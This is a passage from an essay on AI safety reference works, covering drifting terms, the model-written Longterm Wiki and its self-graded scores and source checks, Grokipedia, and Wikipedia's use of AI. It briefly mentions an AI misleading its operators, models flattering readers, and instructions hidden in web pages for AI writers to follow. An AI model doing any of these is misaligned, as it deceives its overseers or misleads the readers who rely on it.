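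A reader who knows only the formal conditions could call an AI corrigible because it shuts down on command, even if it misleads its operators the rest of the time. Someone who knows only Christiano's meaning might hear that nobody has found a corrigible utility function and conclude that nobody can build a helpful AI.

### Old links and old papers

| Method | Example | What an old link opens | Likely mistake |
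|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the page but keep the old name in the title | Squiggle maximizer | The new text | Reading the new lesson into an old post |
| Leave the text and add a gloss | Context disaster | The original text | Treating the newer word as an exact synonym |
| Give each sense its own name or page | Objective robustness; the shutdown problem | The page for one sense | Choosing the wrong sense when the old author didn't specify one |
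| Replace the text without a note | Credit for the paperclip idea | The new text | Not realising that anything has changed |

Even LessWrong's old wiki address now opens the text on squiggles. A reader who follows a link from a post about paperclips can tell from the title that it's the right page, but not which lesson its author had in mind. A link to the current page helps readers who want to know about the subject today, but historians and careful critics need the version from the year of the post.

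A gloss takes the least work and preserves the most, so it suits a term that few people still use. It should include a date, because a phrase like "current terminology" will eventually be wrong, and it should mention any important difference between the old term and the new one. For "context disaster", the editors could have written: "Since about 2022, people have called some of these cases goal misgeneralisation, but that term doesn't require the AI to become smarter."

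Separate names work better for a term still in use, provided that people adopt them. Hubinger's "objective robustness" was precise, and Langosco and colleagues used it before switching to a term that caught on. Readers who find the older term in another paper can match it to the newer one using a footnote in Langosco and colleagues' paper.

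## Reference works written by language models

Arbital and LessWrong's wiki both had too few people to write pages and keep them up to date. Language models can now write pages for a few dollars each. Longterm Wiki, a reference work on AI safety that opened in 2025, has hundreds of pages, and models wrote all of them.

### How Longterm Wiki works

Longterm Wiki lists Ozzie Gooen as its lead and the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small non-profit that makes forecasting tools, as its organisation. Gooen said in a forum comment that he was "not directly writing this wiki". He runs Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with scripts that put the pages together. He advised readers to be a bit paranoid about specifics.

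A basic page costs $3 to $6, and a better one $10 to $30. At $30 each, the 110 articles that Muehlhauser wanted in 2012 would have cost $3,300, less than he had budgeted for one article.

The wiki is for funders, researchers and policymakers who have to decide how to spend their money and time. Gooen wanted it to represent roughly the median view of people who give great weight to the long-term future. It also tracks about 50 disputed questions and the positions of about 30 experts. One suggested use is to find out where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree. A language model that fills in such a database may record a difference in wording as a difference in belief if it doesn't account for the two men using words like "alignment" in different senses.

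The number of pages on Longterm Wiki is unclear. The wiki's page about itself, last edited on 13 February 2026, gives about 550, including some 40 on the project and its internal rules. The home page, *AI Safety Knowledge Base*, gave 641 that month. An index from about April, *Entities & Pages*, lists 1,914 people, organisations and ideas, 564 of which have pages. The three counts probably include different kinds of page.

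### Scores that Claude gives to Claude

Each page comes with data that could help a reader decide how far to trust it. This table shows the data for the wiki's page about itself. The meanings of the two scores come from Longterm Wiki's *Knowledge Base*.

| Item | Value | Meaning | Who or what sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 63 out of 100 | How well developed and accurate the page is | Claude |
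| Importance | 12 out of 100 | How much the topic matters for decisions about AI safety | Apparently Claude |
| Last updated | 13 February 2026 | When the page last changed | Presumably the scripts |
| Summary | Two sentences | What the page covers | Claude |

The project forbids people to set quality scores by hand, and a program enforces the rule. This prevents Gooen from favouring pages he likes, but it also prevents an expert from directly lowering the score of a page they know is wrong.

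The evidence that Claude also sets importance is an error on the page about international coordination. The page had no text for the grading program to read, so in place of a summary it showed the program's message that it could not "assess importance or quality without substantive text".

Claude also rates each page from 0 to 10 for focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and actionability. None of these ratings directly measures whether the page is true, though rigour, which covers the quality and precision of the evidence, comes closest. The scale is meant to be harsh, with 7 or more counting as exceptional, but the wiki's page about itself got at least 7 on four of the six, including 9.5 for focus. Of the 50 pages with the highest quality scores in the index, 32 have exactly 91. The scores could perhaps help a reader avoid the worst pages, but they are little help in choosing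 among the best.

The importance scores are stranger. The research organisation FAR AI gets 85. Reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what its designers wanted, gets 16, though the field's main course has taught the problem near the beginning. The project gives priority to pages whose quality score is lower than their importance score, so the page on AI alignment (quality 91, importance 95) is a priority and the page on deceptive alignment (quality 75, importance 19) is not.

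The summaries contain many precise numbers. According to one, AI control offers a "40-60% catastrophic risk reduction" under certain conditions. Gooen warns that a percentage without a citation might well be a guess by Claude, and someone who reads only the summary can't tell which numbers are guesses and which are findings.

### Checking the sources

By May 2026 the project's software had compared 10,239 records with outside sources. Many were simple facts, such as a person's year of birth or an organisation's annual expenses. The results below are from Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, except the number of partly supported records, which is the 1,363 records with "issues" minus the contradicted and outdated ones.

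| Result | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 7,562 | 74% |
| Partly supported | 1,194 | 12% |
| Contradicted | 141 | 1.4% |
| Outdated | 28 | 0.3% |
| Impossible to verify, including 265 dead links | 1,314 | 13% |

The project reports an accuracy rate of 98%, which it calculates as

confirmed ÷ (confirmed + contradicted + outdated) = 7,562 ÷ 7,731.

This excludes records that the source only partly supports. If those count as errors, the rate falls to 85%. These percentages don't cover statements for which the wiki gives no source.

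A footnote classed as "partial" support can contain a real mistake. Longterm Wiki's *Reducing Hallucinations in AI-Generated Wiki Content* cites a source in its third footnote for the claim that GPT-4 has a hallucination rate of about 3%. The source reports only that GPT-4 was 40% more likely than its predecessor to give factual responses, and that chatbots in general hallucinate between 3% and 27% of the time. Footnote 40 cites a medical study under an identification number that Longterm Wiki's checker marked as wrong. The checker classed both footnotes as "partial", so neither would lower the 98%.

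The project deserves credit for letting anyone look up these failures. But the checker in the second case was Claude Haiku 4.5, and Claude also writes and grades the pages. If the models tend to misread a source in the same way, the error could pass through all three stages. People could test for this by checking a random sample of the confirmed records.

### The entry on AISafety.info

The summary of Longterm Wiki's entry on AISafety.info describes the project as a nonprofit founded by Rob Miles, but the entry's table lists Ashgro as the organisation. This kind of error is easy to miss when facts are checked one at a time.

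Miles started AISafety.info, but its funding request doesn't mention a separate nonprofit. Ashgro is only the legal host. Under this arrangement, often called fiscal sponsorship, an established charity accepts donations for a project that isn't a legal entity. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, sponsored QURI for much of QURI's existence, but that doesn't make it the author of Longterm Wiki.

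A checking program could confirm Miles's name in one source and Ashgro's in another, but a funder who read the two together might still conclude that Miles founded Ashgro, or that Ashgro's staff decide what the answers contain.

Numbers about the project are also hard to check. A model could easily count draft answers along with published ones, and the public copy of the chatbot's document collection gives its size only as a broad range. A checker could not confirm an exact current figure for the answers or the collection from these sources.

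This is one entry, and it can't show how common such errors are in the other 550 or so.

### One version for everybody

In *Wikipedia but written by AIs* (August 2025), a LessWrong member proposed a much larger encyclopedia. It would start with Wikipedia's list of the 1,000 most important topics, and its quality would be judged against Wikipedia's. Generating an article once and showing it to hundreds of people would cost less than answering each of them separately.

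The main attraction was that everyone would read the same text. A chatbot may give each user the answer that user wants to hear, and nobody else sees it. Errors in the encyclopedia would at least be public and the same for everyone. Its managers would also be able to change an editorial rule by editing the models' instructions once, without having to persuade thousands of volunteers.

Readers could comment on articles but not edit them, and the models would decide whether to act on the comments. Several models from different companies would vote on changes or veto them. The article would describe their consensus, and any model that disagreed could explain why on a separate page. This is close to Gwern's plan for LessWrong's wiki, with models in place of members. The main concern in the proposal was that people would hide instructions to the models in web pages, for example in tiny white text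 on a white background, and it offered no solution.

One commenter doubted that a public text would end the flattery. Developers train models on what earns approval, so a model might flatter the average reader's preconceptions instead of the individual's. A slightly different prompt could produce an article with very different opinions, and readers would have no way of knowing. The proposal's author conceded that such an encyclopedia might support popular misconceptions, but still expected it not to endorse each reader's private theory.

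A language model that explains AI safety concepts as the average reader understands them could get some of them wrong. "Paperclip maximizer", for example, has a popular meaning that Yudkowsky rejects, and many more people have repeated that meaning than have read his correction. A model that follows the most common account would reproduce the popular meaning.

Other commenters thought models would do better at smaller jobs. One suggested translating articles between languages, because a few bilingual people could test the results. Another expected models to be good at finding contradictions between pieces of research.

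### Evidence from Grokipedia and Wikipedia

In autumn 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that apparently uses the company's Grok chatbot to write and check its articles. *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia’s future* (Gildersleve, 2025) criticises it as a walled garden that lacks many of Wikipedia's interactive features.

The early evidence on Grokipedia's accuracy is mostly anecdotal. A writer for Prospect found that the entry about him had an invented subtitle for his first book. He could suggest a correction with a source, but only Grok could check the suggestion and make the change. UnHerd's *Grokipedia is another form of online disinformation* describes early reports as mixed. Several people, including the climate academic Roger Pielke, found falsehoods. On slant, it cites a critic who observed that Wikipedia's entry on the theory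 that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory warned readers of "a conspiracy theory", while Grokipedia's did not. The two entries differ, but which one looks biased depends on what the reader already thinks of the theory.

People usually notice errors about themselves or their own subject, so these reports are weak evidence of how often the other articles are wrong. The likely causes of errors also depend on whether a model writes from memory alone or uses retrieved text. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia that a model generates entirely from what it learned in training, so that researchers can see what it knows. The paper warns that a model can get nearly everything right on a fixed set of questions while large areas of weak knowledge go unmeasured. Grokipedia, by contrast, seems to draw on retrieved text, so its mistakes may come from bad sources or misreading as well as bad memory.

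Willison (2025) quotes a Wikipedia guideline of 24 November 2025 against using language models to write new articles from scratch.

Wikipedia editors have had more success when models look for errors. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, by Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, describes CLAIRE, a system that searches Wikipedia for claims that may contradict each other and shows them to a person with the surrounding evidence. In a test, experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same amount of time when they used CLAIRE. The person still decides whether there is a contradiction, and CLAIRE can't help if every page repeats the same mistake.

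### What is scarce now

Muehlhauser and Arbital's founders would have had far fewer problems with writers if a page had cost $30. With language models, a project can now cover subjects that no volunteer finds interesting. It can also rewrite every page when a term changes, whereas LessWrong's editors only partly updated the page about squiggles.

Somebody still has to check the pages, choose which topics deserve one, and give readers a reason to believe them. To estimate the labour of checking, we can assume that a person needs five minutes to compare one of Longterm Wiki's records with its source.

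| Records to check | Number | Hours | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 10,239 | 853 | $21,300 |
| Those the software did not confirm | 2,677 | 223 | $5,600 |
| Those it found contradicted | 141 | 12 | $300 |

By comparison, writing 550 pages at $30 each would cost $16,500. Checking them all by hand would cost more than that, but a check that starts with the records the software flagged as doubtful would cost about a third as much. So models make checking cheaper too, provided they don't confirm too many incorrect records. Checking 200 of the confirmed records by hand would test this and take about 17 hours. Essays are harder to check, because a person can verify a company's revenue in five minutes but not whether a 5,700-word page on AI alignment gives each position fair weight.

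Human review isn't reliable if reviewers are in a hurry. 404 Media's *AI translations are adding hallucinations to Wikipedia articles* reports on OKA, an organisation that pays people by the hour to translate articles with AI tools. OKA required its translators to check their text against the cited sources, but errors still got through. Its president noted that some of the bad cases came from people who had produced unusually large amounts of work in the time they spent.

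Readers can help with the checking, but only if they care enough to ask and someone answers. One reader asked Gooen about a figure of 36% on a page about the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Gooen traced the figure to a report that eight of the 22 American signatories who had died had kept the promise, so it was right.

Deciding what to include is harder to share out. Wikipedia's volunteers argue over which deaths belong on their list of unusual deaths, and have decided that death by beach umbrella no longer qualifies. 404 Media's *Grokipedia is the antithesis of everything that makes Wikipedia good* attributes much of Wikipedia's usefulness to such arguments. A reader who finds the umbrella decision odd can look up who made it and why. Longterm Wiki gives reward hacking an importance score of 16, but no such argument accompanies the score.

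A wiki like this also needs someone to pay attention to it for years, because a script can keep updating the pages but won't detect that readers have stopped trusting them. Foresight Institute's page *Ozzie Gooen* described the wiki in 2026 as his main current project. He has since announced that QURI is moving into maintenance mode, and he told someone interested in taking it over that it had no staff.

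### Competition from chatbots

Many people with a question about AI risk can now ask a general chatbot and may see no reason to visit a specialist site. The chatbot can also restate its answer in simpler words.

Wikipedia offers the best evidence that AI search summaries take readers away from reference sites. TechCrunch's *Wikipedia says traffic is falling due to AI search summaries* (2025) reports Wikipedia's own explanation for the decline. The full headline also lists social video, so AI is only part of the explanation. LessWrong's wiki may be more exposed than most sites, because Habryka thought most of its value so far had come from people who found it through search engines. If the search page answers their question, fewer of them will click through to the wiki.

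None of the AI safety sites seems to have published traffic figures that would show whether chatbots have taken readers away. The AISafety.info team's visitor counts all date from 2023, after ChatGPT came out, so they include no earlier figures for comparison.

A reference work could still be useful with fewer visits, because chatbots need sources. Gooen suggests that people ask their own language model to go through Longterm Wiki and summarise the relevant parts. A good explanation could reach thousands of people this way without a single page view, and a measure like Sempere's hours of reading wouldn't count them. Public pages are also useful because a critic can correct an error there once for everybody, whereas a user who corrects a chatbot usually fixes the mistake only in that conversation.

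Errors can spread the same way. If the 40–60% reduction in risk from AI control was one of Claude's guesses, a chatbot could repeat it and cite Longterm Wiki as the source.
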